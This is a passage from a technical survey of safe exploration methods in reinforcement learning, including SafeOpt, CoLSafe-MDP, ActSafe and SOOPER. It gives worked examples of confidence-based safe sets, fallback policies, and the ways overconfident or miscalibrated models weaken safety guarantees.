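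The safety guarantee still assumes a perfect model. The model of the KUKA arm left out its motor torques and low-level controller, and Magliano and colleagues suggest this caused the small violations when the arm moved faster.

Cai and colleagues also give some evidence that an agent can explore widely under a hard limit. Their guarded agent visited more states than agents with other safety methods, and nearly as many as an agent with no guard. Much of the freedom that filters take away can therefore be recovered without loosening the limit.

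The rest of the objection stands, because a fixed limit can allow only what the designer knew to be safe at the start. Suppose that at least 1 litre per second always flows out of the water tank, but the designer assumed no outflow. Three seconds of filling would then add at most 3 litres, so the agent could safely open the valve with up to 96 litres in the tank. The shield would still block this above 93 litres, however often the agent had measured the outflow, unless the limit could change with new evidence.

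## Limits that widen as evidence accumulates

Several methods let an agent extend its own limits using measurements, such as the outflow from a water tank. The agent starts with a few actions known to be safe and adds others once even a pessimistic reading of its data shows that they are safe.

### The admission test

Suppose every action $a$ has a safety value, higher values are safer, and a value below a threshold $h$ is a violation. The agent doesn't know these values but can estimate them from noisy measurements. It admits an action only if

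$$\mu(a) - \beta\,\sigma(a) \ge h.$$

Here $\mu(a)$ is the agent's best estimate of the action's safety value, and $\sigma(a)$ is the standard deviation of that estimate. It reflects epistemic uncertainty, so $\sigma(a)$ shrinks as data come in. The designer chooses $\beta$, the number of standard deviations to allow for error. If $\beta$ is large enough, the true value almost always lies between $\mu - \beta\sigma$ and $\mu + \beta\sigma$, and the test uses the pessimistic end of this interval. The actions that pass the test form the agent's safe set.

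The agent then repeatedly tries the admitted action that would teach it most, usually the one with the widest interval. After each trial, it updates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with the result and checks again which actions to admit.

These methods generalise from tested actions to similar ones, here by using a known limit on how fast safety can change between them. For example, a machine might have numbered settings and a safety threshold of 0. Setting 0 has a measured safety of 1.0, and an engineer knows that safety changes by at most 0.4 per unit of setting. The safety of setting 2 is then at least $1.0 - 0.8 = 0.2$, so the agent can try it, but the safety of setting 3 could be as low as −0.2, so the agent can't try that setting.

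The agent now measures setting 2 and gets 0.9 ± 0.1. The value there is at least 0.8, which leaves room for two more steps of 0.4, so the agent admits every setting up to 4:

| Setting | Worst case after measuring setting 0 | Worst case after measuring setting 2 as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| 5 | −1.0 | −0.4 |

In the formula, setting 3 began with $\mu = 1.0$ and $\beta\sigma = 1.2$, and the new measurement changed these to 0.9 and 0.5. The best estimate got slightly worse, but the agent could admit the setting because the uncertainty fell by more than half.

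The agent measured setting 2 because it had the widest interval of the admitted settings. An agent that only maximized reward might have stayed at setting 0 if the machine did well there, and it would never have learned that setting 4 is safe.

### From machine settings to terrain

In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) trace this kind of test to SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and others published in 2015. SafeOpt gets $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model whose predictions are less certain farther from existing data. Researchers have used SafeOpt and its successors on real systems with good results. But in *ACTSAFE*, As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) point out that these methods work only for policies with few adjustable numbers, such as a simple motor controller.

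SafeOpt can also jump straight to any setting it has certified. A robot has to travel, so it can use a safe place only if it can get there and leave safely. Moldovan and Abbeel had already required a way back in 2012. In 2016, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause combined this requirement with the confidence test for Markov decision processes with finitely many states. In 2017, Berkenkamp and others covered continuous states, but their method needed someone to reset the system after every time step.

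Murali and colleagues' own algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, shows how the pieces fit together. Their example is a rover on Mars that can measure how safe the ground is only by driving onto it. The rover knows where each move leads. It certifies a grid cell $s$ if there is a cell $s'$ in its present safe set with

$$l(s') - L\,\|s - s'\| \ge h,$$

where $l(s')$ is the lower end of the confidence interval at $s'$ and $L$ is the most that safety can change per unit of distance. This is the calculation from the settings example. The rover adds a certified cell to its safe set only if it can get there in one step from that set and can return to the set through certified cells.

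The rover chooses its next destination from the cells on the edge of the safe set, from which one move leads to a cell that might be safe but lacks a certificate. It takes the shortest safe route to the edge cell with the widest interval and measures the ground along the way. When all the intervals in the safe set are narrow enough, it stops exploring and collects reward inside the set.

The rover uses each certified cell to certify others, so one wrong interval can lead to many wrong certifications. The proof therefore requires all the intervals to hold at once. On a test grid with 400 cells, two unknown quantities per cell (safety and reward) and an overall failure probability of 5%, each interval can have at most a 1 in 16,000 chance of failing.

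### Cheaper calculations

With a Gaussian process, the time to compute an update grows with the cube of the number of measurements, which is a problem for a rover with a small computer. Murali and colleagues instead estimate the safety of a cell as a weighted average of the measurements taken within a distance $\lambda$ of it. Each new measurement changes only a few stored sums for nearby cells, so an update takes the same time however much data the rover has.

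The simpler estimate is less precise. Because it averages over places that may differ, it has an error of up to $L\lambda$ that more data cannot remove. With the values from the 400-cell test, one measurement gives an interval of about ±0.33 and a hundred give about ±0.10, but the interval never gets narrower than ±0.08. The algorithm also needs more rounds of exploration than the Gaussian-process method.

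Murali and colleagues compared the new method with SNO-MDP, a Gaussian-process method from 2020, on real elevation data from a crater region on Mars, counting slopes of more than 29 degrees as unsafe. The new method explored in 0.79 seconds with no violations, while SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds and had one. The new method's final policy earned an average reward of 0.98, compared with 0.57 for SNO-MDP.

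They also report that the new method certified 1,979 safe states and SNO-MDP only 674. These counts are hard to interpret. The paper describes a grid of 1,600 cells (40 by 40), a sixth of them unsafe, so 1,979 cannot be the number of different safe cells, and the paper doesn't explain what else it might be. SNO-MDP also ran with a rule that stops exploration early once the best route seems to lie well inside the safe set, so its lower count is unsurprising. The difference in speed is more convincing because it follows from how the two methods do their calculations.

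### Widening a set of policies

The Mars rover can judge places one at a time because the result of each move is known in advance. When a robot's dynamics are uncertain, so are the places an action will lead to. ActSafe, an algorithm by As and colleagues, therefore applies the confidence test to whole policies.

ActSafe learns a model that predicts the next state as $\mu_n(s,a)$ with uncertainty $\sigma_n(s,a)$, where $n$ is the episode. Any dynamics that stay within $\beta_n\sigma_n$ of the prediction everywhere, and that earlier episodes haven't ruled out, count as plausible. If $\mathcal{M}_n$ is the set of plausible dynamics, the pessimistic cost of a policy $\pi$ is its cost under the worst of them:

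$$P_n(\pi) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}_n} J_c(\pi, f).$$

The agent admits a new policy $\pi$ if there is a policy $\pi'$ in the safe set with

$$P_n(\pi') + D(\pi, \pi') \le d,$$

where $D(\pi,\pi')$ is the most that the cost can rise when the agent switches from $\pi'$ to $\pi$. This is the settings example again, with the sign reversed because a high cost is bad.

Among the admitted policies, the agent picks the one that leads through the states and actions where its model is most uncertain:

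$$\pi_n = \arg\max_{\pi \in \mathcal{S}_n}\ \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}_n}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \|\sigma_{n-1}(s_t, \pi(s_t))\|\right].$$

$\mathcal{S}_n$ is the safe set. For a fixed number of episodes, the agent ignores reward and follows this rule. As the model improves, the worst plausible case becomes less bad and more policies pass the test. When those episodes end, the agent looks for the policy with the highest reward in the set.

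As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the agent uses has an expected cost within the budget $d$. They assume that the designer provides at least one safe policy, costs and dynamics change gradually, random disturbances follow a normal distribution, and the dynamics belong to a known class of smooth functions. They also prove that the agent ends up within a chosen distance $\epsilon$ of the best policy it could have reached by safe steps. Their bound on the number of episodes this takes grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length raises the bound at least 64-fold.

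The distance $D$ is also extremely restrictive. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps, each step costs at most 1 and the budget is 25. Even if the known policy has a worst-case cost of zero, the agent can admit only policies whose actions shift the next state by at most about 0.0025% of the size of the random disturbances. As and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is difficult to implement in this form. The practical version drops $D$ and admits any policy whose worst-case cost under the current model is within the budget.

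With a Gaussian process as its model, ActSafe explored two small simulated problems, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, for ten episodes without violating the safety constraint. The same algorithm without the pessimism violated the constraint but eventually reached a higher reward.

They then gave the agent camera images from Safety Gym and replaced the Gaussian process with several neural networks, using the disagreement between their predictions as $\sigma$. Networks that start with random weights cannot predict what is dangerous, so the agent had a warm-up of 200,000 steps, or 200 full episodes, in which nothing penalised unsafe behaviour. This was less than 5% of all the data it collected. As and colleagues imagine a supervised setting for this phase, and a real robot would need one. After the warm-up, ActSafe had far fewer violations than the other algorithms in the comparison, though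 still some.

### Exploring with a fallback

Later methods check that the agent can still get back to safety from where it is, instead of explicitly building the set of safe policies. Wendl and colleagues mention a 2025 method by Prajapat and others that does this with *model predictive control*, in which the agent plans some way ahead at each step, carries out the first action and then plans again. The plan ensures that the agent can always return to a safe state.

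Wendl and colleagues' own algorithm, SOOPER, relies on a *fallback policy*, a cautious policy that the designer believes to be safe. The learner proposes an action $a_t$ at each step, and the agent carries it out only if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q_n(s_t, a_t) < d.$$

Otherwise the fallback policy chooses the action. Here $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far in the episode. $Q_n(s_t,a_t)$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes $a_t$ and then hands over to the fallback policy for good:

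$$Q_n(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \bigl(c(s_k,a_k) + \lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\|\bigr)\right].$$

The agent calculates this expectation with its learned model, starting from $s$ and $a$. The term with $\lambda$ adds a penalty for uncertainty, so a route through unfamiliar states gets a high total penalty even if the model predicts no accident there.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has a cost budget of 10 and a discount factor of 0.99, and has accumulated a discounted cost of 4 after 50 steps. The learner proposes driving through a narrow gap beside the stairs. The model predicts a further cost of 5, and the penalty for uncertainty adds 7. Since $0.99^{50}$ is about 0.605, the total is $4 + 0.605 \times 12 \approx 11.3$, which is over the budget, so the fallback policy takes over. Some episodes later, the robot has learned more about how it moves in tight spaces,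 and the penalty has dropped to 3. The same action in the same situation now gives a total of $4 + 0.605 \times 8 \approx 8.8$, which is within the budget, so the robot drives through.

The rule lets the agent visit places that the fallback policy would avoid, as long as the fallback policy can get it out again at an acceptable cost. A filter that only allowed actions similar to the fallback policy's would be much more restrictive.

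### Planning around the fallback

The learner also has to find out that triggering the fallback policy is usually a poor outcome. It trains mostly inside the learned model, where accidents do no harm. In this simulation, an episode ends when the learner picks an action that would trigger the fallback policy in reality, and the learner receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback policy would earn from there.

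If the fallback policy would earn 30 points from some state and the learner can safely earn 50 by continuing differently, it learns to continue. Otherwise, it accepts the 30. In earlier methods of this type, the designer had to choose the size of the final reward. If it is too low, the learner avoids the fallback policy too strongly, and if it is too high, the learner steers toward it.

Ending the episode removes the constraint from the planning problem, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can solve it without the penalty weights that Lagrangian methods have to adjust. When Wendl and colleagues did not end the episode, the agent still incurred high costs on two of the tasks, because it had no training signal showing which actions would trigger the fallback policy.

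In planning, the learner also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. The safety rule counts that same uncertainty as a penalty, so the agent explores unfamiliar states only as far as the rule allows. ActSafe explores first and looks for reward later, whereas SOOPER does both at once.

### What the SOOPER theorem guarantees

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. It needs the following:

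- Random disturbances are independent and normally distributed.
- The dynamics, reward and cost change gradually, and the designer knows how fast they can change.
- The dynamics belong to a class of smooth functions, with a known limit on their complexity.
- The fallback policy meets the budget under every version of the dynamics that is plausible at the start.
- The model is calibrated, meaning that the true dynamics always lie within $\beta_n\sigma_n$ of its predictions.

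If the model's uncertainty estimates are wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. Even when it holds, it limits only the average cost.

A second theorem shows that the regret over $N$ episodes grows no faster than $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma$ is the most the data could reveal about the dynamics. This bound, divided by the number of episodes, goes to zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$. That is a reasonable assumption for very smooth dynamics, but less so for a robot that often collides with objects.

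The proof also fixes the weight $\lambda$ that turns uncertainty into cost, which can be very large. With a discount factor of 0.99, four state variables, $\beta = 2$, disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.1 and costs of at most 1, it is about 5,900. A model uncertainty of 0.0001 at every step would add about 59 to the estimated cost of an episode, more than twice a budget of 25, so an agent with this weight would almost always hand over to the fallback policy. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues chose the weight themselves. Higher values kept costs within the budget more reliably, and lower ones gave better performance. They also estimated uncertainty from the disagreement between neural networks, which nobody has proved to be calibrated, so the experiments are separate evidence rather than a direct test of the theorem.

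### SOOPER in simulation and on a real car

Wendl and colleagues first trained fallback policies in simulators with slightly wrong physics, such as a pole of the wrong length. They made these policies cautious by training them on many randomised versions of the physics and raising the cost wherever the versions produced different next states. They then tested whether SOOPER could improve on the fallback policies under the true physics. SOOPER kept to the budget throughout learning on all five tasks, with five random seeds each. On every task it did at least as well as any competing algorithm that also kept to the budget.

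They usually averaged costs over 128 runs, so these results don't show how bad the worst run was. But they summed the costs without discounting, which is stricter than the theorem's guarantee.

The agent also coped with some conditions that the theorem doesn't cover. Random errors of up to 0.25 in its commands, on a scale from −1 to 1, caused no violations, although the fallback policies had been trained without them. In another test, the researchers halved the radius of the goal that a robot had to reach, which made it much harder to find. A fallback that simply braked kept the robot safe, but it learned more slowly than with a fallback that could already search for larger goals. A learner that started from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes, whichever fallback it had, so prior knowledge helped the agent find reward as well as avoid harm.

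The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Each tyre hit counted against a safety limit by the amount of the car's kinetic energy, so a crash at twice the speed counted four times as much. The fallback policy came from a physics simulator that didn't match the car exactly, and both the steering and the position measurements were delayed. Across five random seeds, SOOPER by the end earned roughly twice as much reward as the fallback policy, and the average safety total stayed within the limit throughout.

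A second version of the test used a fallback policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of driving, rather than in the simulator. SOOPER improved on that policy too. But the car had collected those steps using the simulator's policy, so the data still depended on having a decent simulator.

These are good results for learning on a physical machine, but the car drove in a small arena with three fixed obstacles, and people could return it to the start after each run. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an open problem, along with strict limits for particular states.

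### How the safe set and the model hold each other back

A better model lets an agent certify more actions as safe, but the agent can collect the data to improve its model only by taking actions it has already certified. Yang and colleagues worked out what happens when this process runs until it stops.

A *feasible zone* is the set of permitted state-action pairs. Each pair must satisfy the safety constraint, and every next state possible under the model must have at least one action in the zone. An uncertain model allows many possible next states, so few pairs qualify.

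Yang and colleagues prove that once the agent has found the largest zone its present model allows, the zone can grow only if the agent rules out a possible next state for some pair outside it. All the agent's data come from inside the zone, so it must draw conclusions about pairs it has never tried, which requires an assumption about continuity. Suppose the next state changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the pair. If a tested pair leads to a state $x$, then an untested pair one unit away must lead to a state within $L$ of $x$, and the agent can rule out every state further away.

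Their algorithm alternates between finding the largest zone under the current model and using all the data from that zone to shorten the lists as much as it can. The zone never shrinks and the model never gets vaguer. When both stop changing, the process has reached what Yang and colleagues call the equilibrium of safe exploration.

Where it stops can depend very sharply on the prior knowledge. One of their tests is a *double integrator*, a simple object whose speed the agent changes and whose position follows from its speed. The true value of $L$ is 1.73. They ran the algorithm with that value and with cautious overestimates:

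| Assumed $L$ | Rounds until it stopped | Share of the largest truly safe zone that it found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

Overestimating $L$ by 10% adds two rounds, but overestimating it by about 15% prevents nearly all expansion of the safe zone. Each list began with at most 12 wrong next states besides the true one. With $L = 2.00$, an average of 12.0 wrong states remained outside the largest safe zone, so the agent could rule out almost none there. It therefore couldn't take the first steps outward, which would have given it the data for later ones. With the correct $L$, an average of 5.6 wrong states remained, few enough to certify the whole zone.

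The agent's starting knowledge matters in the same way. When the agent knew the exact dynamics for states and actions within a distance of 1 from the resting position, it found 0.44% of the zone. When the distance for states was 2, it found the whole zone.

The algorithm did less well on a pendulum, where it stopped at 52% of the largest safe zone, but it reached 96% on a simulated unicycle that had to avoid a rectangular obstacle. It had no violations on any of the three problems. All three are small, with a limited number of values for position, speed and action, and the method would be hard to scale up. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for shortening the lists completely. Even the approximate version that Yang and colleagues used can take eight times as long when the number of state-action pairs doubles.

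They suggest starting with a value of $L$ that is surely too high and lowering it gradually until the zone is a useful size, but never below the true value, since the guarantee would then fail. This advice is hard to follow, because a designer who doesn't know the true value can't tell when to stop. Past data can provide an estimate, at least for the region they cover.

### Safe places that the agent never finds

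Suppose the machine from the settings example has a true safety of 0.3 at setting 4, −0.1 at settings 5 and 6, 0.3 at setting 7 and 0.7 at setting 8. These values stay within the limit of 0.4 per unit. Settings 7 and 8 are safe, and setting 8 may be the most productive of all. The agent will never try either, because even a perfect measurement at setting 4 gives a worst case of −0.9 at setting 7.

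A certificate based only on distance cannot extend past unsafe settings to safe ones beyond them, however many measurements the agent takes. If the agent could certify setting 7 from setting 4, the same calculation would also certify settings 5 and 6, which are closer but unsafe.

Yang and colleagues note that exploration will probably stay in the connected region where it began unless someone restarts the agent in another region. The owner of our vacuum cleaner can easily do this by carrying it upstairs. But an agent that adjusts the dose of a drug can't be moved this way if the only path from one safe range to another leads through a harmful one, so it should stay in the range it is in.

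It is more of a pity when the agent stops although nothing dangerous lies ahead. Say the true values are 0.3 at setting 4, 0.2 at setting 5 and 0.5 at setting 6. All three are safe, but the worst case at setting 5 is $0.3 - 0.4 = -0.1$, so the agent stays where it is. Finer settings would solve this. If a setting measures $v$ with an error of at most $e$, the agent can go on by up to

$$\frac{v - e}{0.4}$$

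units. With an exact measurement of 0.3 it could move to 4.75, measure again and continue from there. With an error of 0.1 it could go to 4.5. It gets stuck only where the measured safety is no larger than the error, so the quality of the measurements partly determines how much of the safe region the agent can find. For Murali and colleagues' estimator, this error can't fall below $L\lambda$.

Guarantees of near-optimal performance depend on the starting set. ActSafe approaches the best policy that the agent can reach by safe steps from that set, but a much better safe policy may exist elsewhere. If the starting set is tiny, a "near-optimal" policy can still perform poorly.

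SOOPER's regret bound is stronger on this point because it compares the agent with the best safe policy. But its assumption about the fallback policy is also stronger than the summary above suggests. Besides meeting the budget, the fallback policy must be able to take over from the best safe policy in *every* state without increasing the cost. This may be nearly true of a car that can brake almost anywhere. But if a robot learned its fallback policy from a year of data on the ground floor, the policy may be safe there, and the data still wouldn't show what it would do at the top of the stairs.

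## When a learned model is confident and wrong

An agent that widens its own limits uses its model both to predict what an action will do and to estimate how far off that prediction could be. A poor prediction does little harm if the estimated error is large enough to cover it, because the agent then holds back. If the estimated error is too small, the agent may go ahead with an unsafe action.

### The condition behind the proofs

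Let $f(s,a)$ be the true next state apart from random disturbances, $\mu_n(s,a)$ the model's prediction in episode $n$, and $\sigma_n(s,a)$ its stated uncertainty. The safety proofs for ActSafe and SOOPER need multipliers $\beta_n$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|f(s,a) - \mu_n(s,a)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s,\ a \text{ and } n.$$

SafeOpt needs the same condition for its safety values.

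The safety proofs require much more than calibration in the everyday sense. A calibrated model still misses occasionally, and all its misses may come where they are most dangerous. The proofs need a model that, with high probability, misses nowhere. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) traces the safety guarantee to this condition and notes that, in practice, the condition depends on well-calibrated settings, correct assumptions about noise and the choice of *kernel*, the formula that determines how alike the model expects two inputs to be.

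A small error in the stated uncertainty can be enough to cause harm. Take a robot with a safety budget of 10 that has already incurred a cost of 6. SOOPER's rule lets the learner's action run only if the cost so far, the predicted further cost and a penalty for uncertainty add up to less than the budget. Leaving out discounting, say the model predicts a further cost of 2 and the penalty is 5 times the stated uncertainty. If the model states an uncertainty of 0.2, the total is

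$$6 + 2 + 5 \times 0.2 = 9,$$

and the action runs. If the correct uncertainty is 0.5, the total should have been

$$6 + 2 + 5 \times 0.5 = 10.5,$$

and the fallback policy should have taken over. The prediction, the penalty weight and the budget are the same in both lines, so the error in the stated uncertainty alone decides what the robot does.

If the model always understated its uncertainty by a factor of 2.5, a designer who knew this could get the right decision by raising the penalty weight from 5 to 12.5. But the size of the error usually varies from place to place. If the model's uncertainty estimate at the stairs is 0.01 and the correct value is 0.5, the weight would have to be 250, and the fallback policy would then be in control almost everywhere else. If the estimate at the stairs is 0, raising the weight has no effect there.

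### A smoothness bound that someone guessed

For models based on Gaussian processes, theory provides a multiplier that makes the condition hold. It has the form

$$\beta_t = B + \nu_t, \qquad B \ge \|f\|_k,$$

where $\nu_t$ allows for noise in the measurements. The *norm* $\|f\|_k$ is a single number for how strongly the unknown function varies, measured against what the kernel leads one to expect. Nobody can calculate it without knowing the function, so the designer has to supply the bound $B$.

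An agent cannot tell from the model's uncertainty that $B$ is too small. With fixed settings, a Gaussian process calculates $\sigma$ from the kernel and the locations of the agent's measurements, not from the measured values. A result far from the prediction therefore shifts $\mu$ but leaves $\sigma$ as small as an expected result would have.

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when people guess the multiplier. Safe Bayesian optimisation is the family of methods that includes SafeOpt. As far as they knew, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the theoretical multiplier with a rule of thumb, such as a constant 2, 3 or 4. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10, for which the theoretical multiplier is more than 10. For each function, they fitted a Gaussian process to each of 10,000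 sets of noisy measurements and checked whether intervals with a multiplier of 2 contained the whole function. On average, the intervals failed for 27% of the data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 39 percentage points, so the intervals must have nearly always held for some functions and failed most of the time for others.

An interval can fail far from the safety threshold and do no harm, so they also ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with norm 10:

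| How the agent decided what was safe | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Norm bound of 2.5 (too small) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Norm bound of 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Norm bound of 20 (too large) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

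Final performance is how far the agent got from the safety threshold towards the best possible value. The runs with a bound of 2.5 used the theoretical formula and aimed for a failure probability of at most 1%, a guarantee that should hold for each function separately. The average failure rate was 0.859%, but on the worst function the agent failed more than thirteen times as often as allowed. An engineer with one machine faces only one function and does not know whether it is among the bad ones.

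The last two columns show that agents with a bound that was too small performed better than those with the correct one, and that far fewer of their runs got stuck at the start. A designer who tunes the bound for performance will therefore tend to choose one that is too small, and will usually see no accident that reveals the mistake.

Choosing a generous bound is hard. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to turn realistic engineering knowledge into a number for the norm, so a designer cannot tell whether 20 is generous or too low. Two years later, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, still report that practitioners rely on rules of thumb that invalidate the safety guarantees. The reinforcement learning proofs have the same gap. Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues both assume a known bound on the norm of the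 dynamics, and Murali and colleagues avoid the norm but assume a known limit on how fast safety can change.

### Ensembles that agree on the same mistake

Designers who use neural networks instead of Gaussian processes usually train several and take their disagreement as $\sigma$. If $f$ is now the quantity that the networks predict, one can write the prediction of network $k$ as

$$f_k(s,a) = f(s,a) + b(s,a) + e_k(s,a),$$

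where $b$ is an error that all the networks share and $e_k$ is an error of that network alone. The spread between the predictions reflects only the $e_k$, because the shared error moves all of them by the same amount.

Suppose five networks predict further costs of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and the real cost is 6. Their standard deviation is about 0.07, so the average prediction is wrong by more than fifty times the stated uncertainty. Adding a thousand more networks of the same kind would only make the estimate of that standard deviation more precise.

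Networks make the same errors because they usually share training data, design and inputs. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, by Liu, Peng and colleagues, describes a system for driving, robot control and games that trains a group of small networks of the same design on the same batches of data. Each network gets its description of the current state from the same encoder, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers. If that encoder produced the same numbers for the border of a rug and the edge of a step, no network in the group could tell them apart, and they would all predict solid floor. Giving some of the networks a different sensor would probably help more than giving them different starting weights.

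Disagreement between the networks is still useful because it tends to be high in places unlike anything in the data, where training hasn't constrained their guesses. But low disagreement shows only that the networks learned the same thing, which may be wrong.

### Planners that seek out errors

A model can be right on average and still be badly wrong about the plan the agent chooses, because picking the plan with the lowest estimated cost favors plans whose cost the model underestimates. Suppose a planner compares 100 routes against a budget of 10, and each route would actually bring the robot's total cost to 11. The model's estimates are correct on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1. About 16 of the 100 routes will then appear to meet the budget, and the lowest estimate will be about 8.5. With 10,000 routes, the lowest estimate would be about 7.1.

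The more thoroughly an agent searches a learned model, the more likely it is to find actions whose reward the model overestimates. SOOPER and many other methods search very thoroughly, because they train the policy on large numbers of simulated episodes. Liu and colleagues warn that an agent may fit its behaviour to such errors in the model. Errors also accumulate when a model predicts from its own earlier predictions. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the gap between predicted and actual reward grew from about 0.04 in the first frame to 1.3 in the tenth.

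Penalising uncertainty counters this if the stated uncertainty is large wherever the prediction is poor. Otherwise the planner can also exploit errors in the uncertainty, and it will favour routes where the estimates of cost and uncertainty are both too low. The proofs therefore need the condition to hold for every state and action at once. If it does, the planner will not find a route whose real cost exceeds its worst-case estimate, however extensively it searches.

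### Hidden causes and changing dynamics

Sometimes a model is certain because it lacks a variable that affects the outcome. Imagine a robot vacuum cleaner that has braked 500 times on dry tiles and always stopped in 19 to 21 centimetres. It cannot sense moisture. On the first wet day it needs 60 centimetres, but the model represents this as the same state and action as the 500 earlier stops. Another 500 stops on dry tiles would only make the model more certain.

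The cart whose brake acted one step late had a similar problem, since its shield had no record of which commands were still waiting to take effect. Vignola and colleagues dealt with real delays of this kind in a remote-controlled race car. They gave their model the last five state measurements instead of only the latest, so it could infer part of what one measurement leaves out. That works for a short delay, but a robot's past measurements contain no information about the first wet floor it meets.

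Dynamics can also change after the model has learned them. The usual formulas ignore the age of the data, so a measurement from before a robot's wheels wore down counts as much as one from this morning. Some methods make this worse by keeping only the possibilities consistent with every model so far. SOOPER does this in theory with its plausible dynamics, and SafeOpt does it with its intervals. This is sensible if the truth lies in every interval, because it then also lies in their overlap.

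An agent that keeps only the overlap between successive interval estimates can become more certain and wrong if an earlier estimate no longer holds. Suppose early measurements put a robot's stopping distance between 18 and 22 centimetres, and wear then increases it to 27. A later model, based on recent and noisier data, correctly gives 21 to 29. The overlap is 21 to 22, which is narrower than either interval and excludes the true distance.

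### Why the error lasts

More data would correct most of these mistakes, but false certainty affects which data the agent collects. The agent usually uses the same number, $\sigma$, to decide whether an action is safe enough to try and where it has most to learn. When $\sigma$ is too small, the agent can judge an unsafe action safe and see no reason to collect more data before trying it. SafeOpt, for instance, measures the most uncertain of its promising settings first, so it tends to leave a setting with a falsely narrow interval until last.

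A false belief that a route is bad can last forever. A robot that is sure the hallway leads to a drop never enters the hallway, so it never sees the floor there. The robot loses reward because of this mistake but does no damage.

The agent tests the opposite belief, that an action is harmless, whenever it acts on it, but often poorly. Rare damage seldom shows up in a short run of trials, and the clean record makes the model more confident. If the damage appears hours later or where the agent cannot observe it, every trial looks like a success. If the first visible failure is irreversible, the agent discovers its mistake too late to undo the harm.

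Strong beliefs also take strong evidence to overturn. Suppose an agent sees a dark strip ahead and puts the odds at a million to one that it is a rug and not a step. If it then notices a shadow that is ten times more likely with a step than with a rug, the odds fall to 100,000 to one, and the agent is still too certain to stop. It would need six independent clues of that strength to reach even odds, and it will not look for them if it sees no reason to.

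Liu and colleagues describe how a flawed model and poor exploration can reinforce each other. The model directs exploration to uninformative or implausible places, and the poor data collected there keep it flawed. The policy that learns from this model explores badly in turn.

### Correcting the stated uncertainty

The most direct remedy is to test the model on data it has not trained on and rescale its uncertainty. A 90% interval normally extends about 1.64 standard deviations either side of the prediction. The tester divides the size of each prediction error by the model's stated standard deviation and finds the value that 90% of the results stay below. If that value is 4.1 instead of 1.64, the model understates its uncertainty by a factor of 2.5. In the example with the budget of 10, multiplying 0.2 by 2.5 gives the correct 0.5, and the fallback policy takes over.

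Wendl and colleagues point to a recalibration method of this general kind, which Kuleshov and others published in 2018. It can make the intervals right on average for data like the held-out data, but those data come from places the agent has already been, under policies it has already used. A planner searching for better routes will soon leave those places, and the correction factor may no longer apply. Recalibration therefore reduces failures but does not restore the guarantee, which needs the intervals to hold everywhere.

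Checking coverage on fresh data is still worthwhile because it tests the assumption itself. The costs and rewards that Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues measured on their race cars are only indirect evidence of calibration. An overconfident model can have a clean safety record if the course is easy or the fallback policy is good.

A different approach keeps correcting the intervals while the agent works. *Conformal prediction* sets the width of an interval from the errors observed so far. Online versions widen the intervals after a miss and narrow them slightly after a success, so the long-run share of misses settles near a chosen rate. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) uses this to guarantee a limit on unsafe trials whatever the shape of the safety function, without needing a smoothness bound. However, the designer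 has to accept a violation rate above zero, such as about five unsafe trials in a hundred. This may suit a factory where a violation spoils a batch of paint, but it would be useless for a helicopter, where one violation could cause a crash.

### Penalties and several plausible models

Penalties on uncertainty make the agent more cautious about the model's estimates but don't correct them. SOOPER's proof relies on these penalties, but it also assumes that the model is calibrated, which is in doubt. With an ensemble, the penalties reduce failures only to the extent that its members disagree more where the model is wrong.

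Liu and colleagues use disagreement among networks to filter imagined episodes. They flag a step if its uncertainty is unusually high compared with other imagined steps equally far into the future, and they discard an episode if it has too many flagged steps. Because the standard is relative, the filter would discard the same episodes even if all the model's uncertainties were too low by the same factor. It also keeps any episode on which the networks agree, even if they are all wrong.

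They tested the complete system, which also rewards the agent for exploring uncertain places, in the driving simulator CARLA. After 100,000 training steps, it earned an average reward of 476 and drove 502 metres, compared with 375 and 391 metres for DreamerV3, the system they built on. Crash intensity also rose, from 2,449 to 3,064. If that figure is a total for each drive, crash intensity per metre was about the same, so these results give no evidence that the agent drove more safely.

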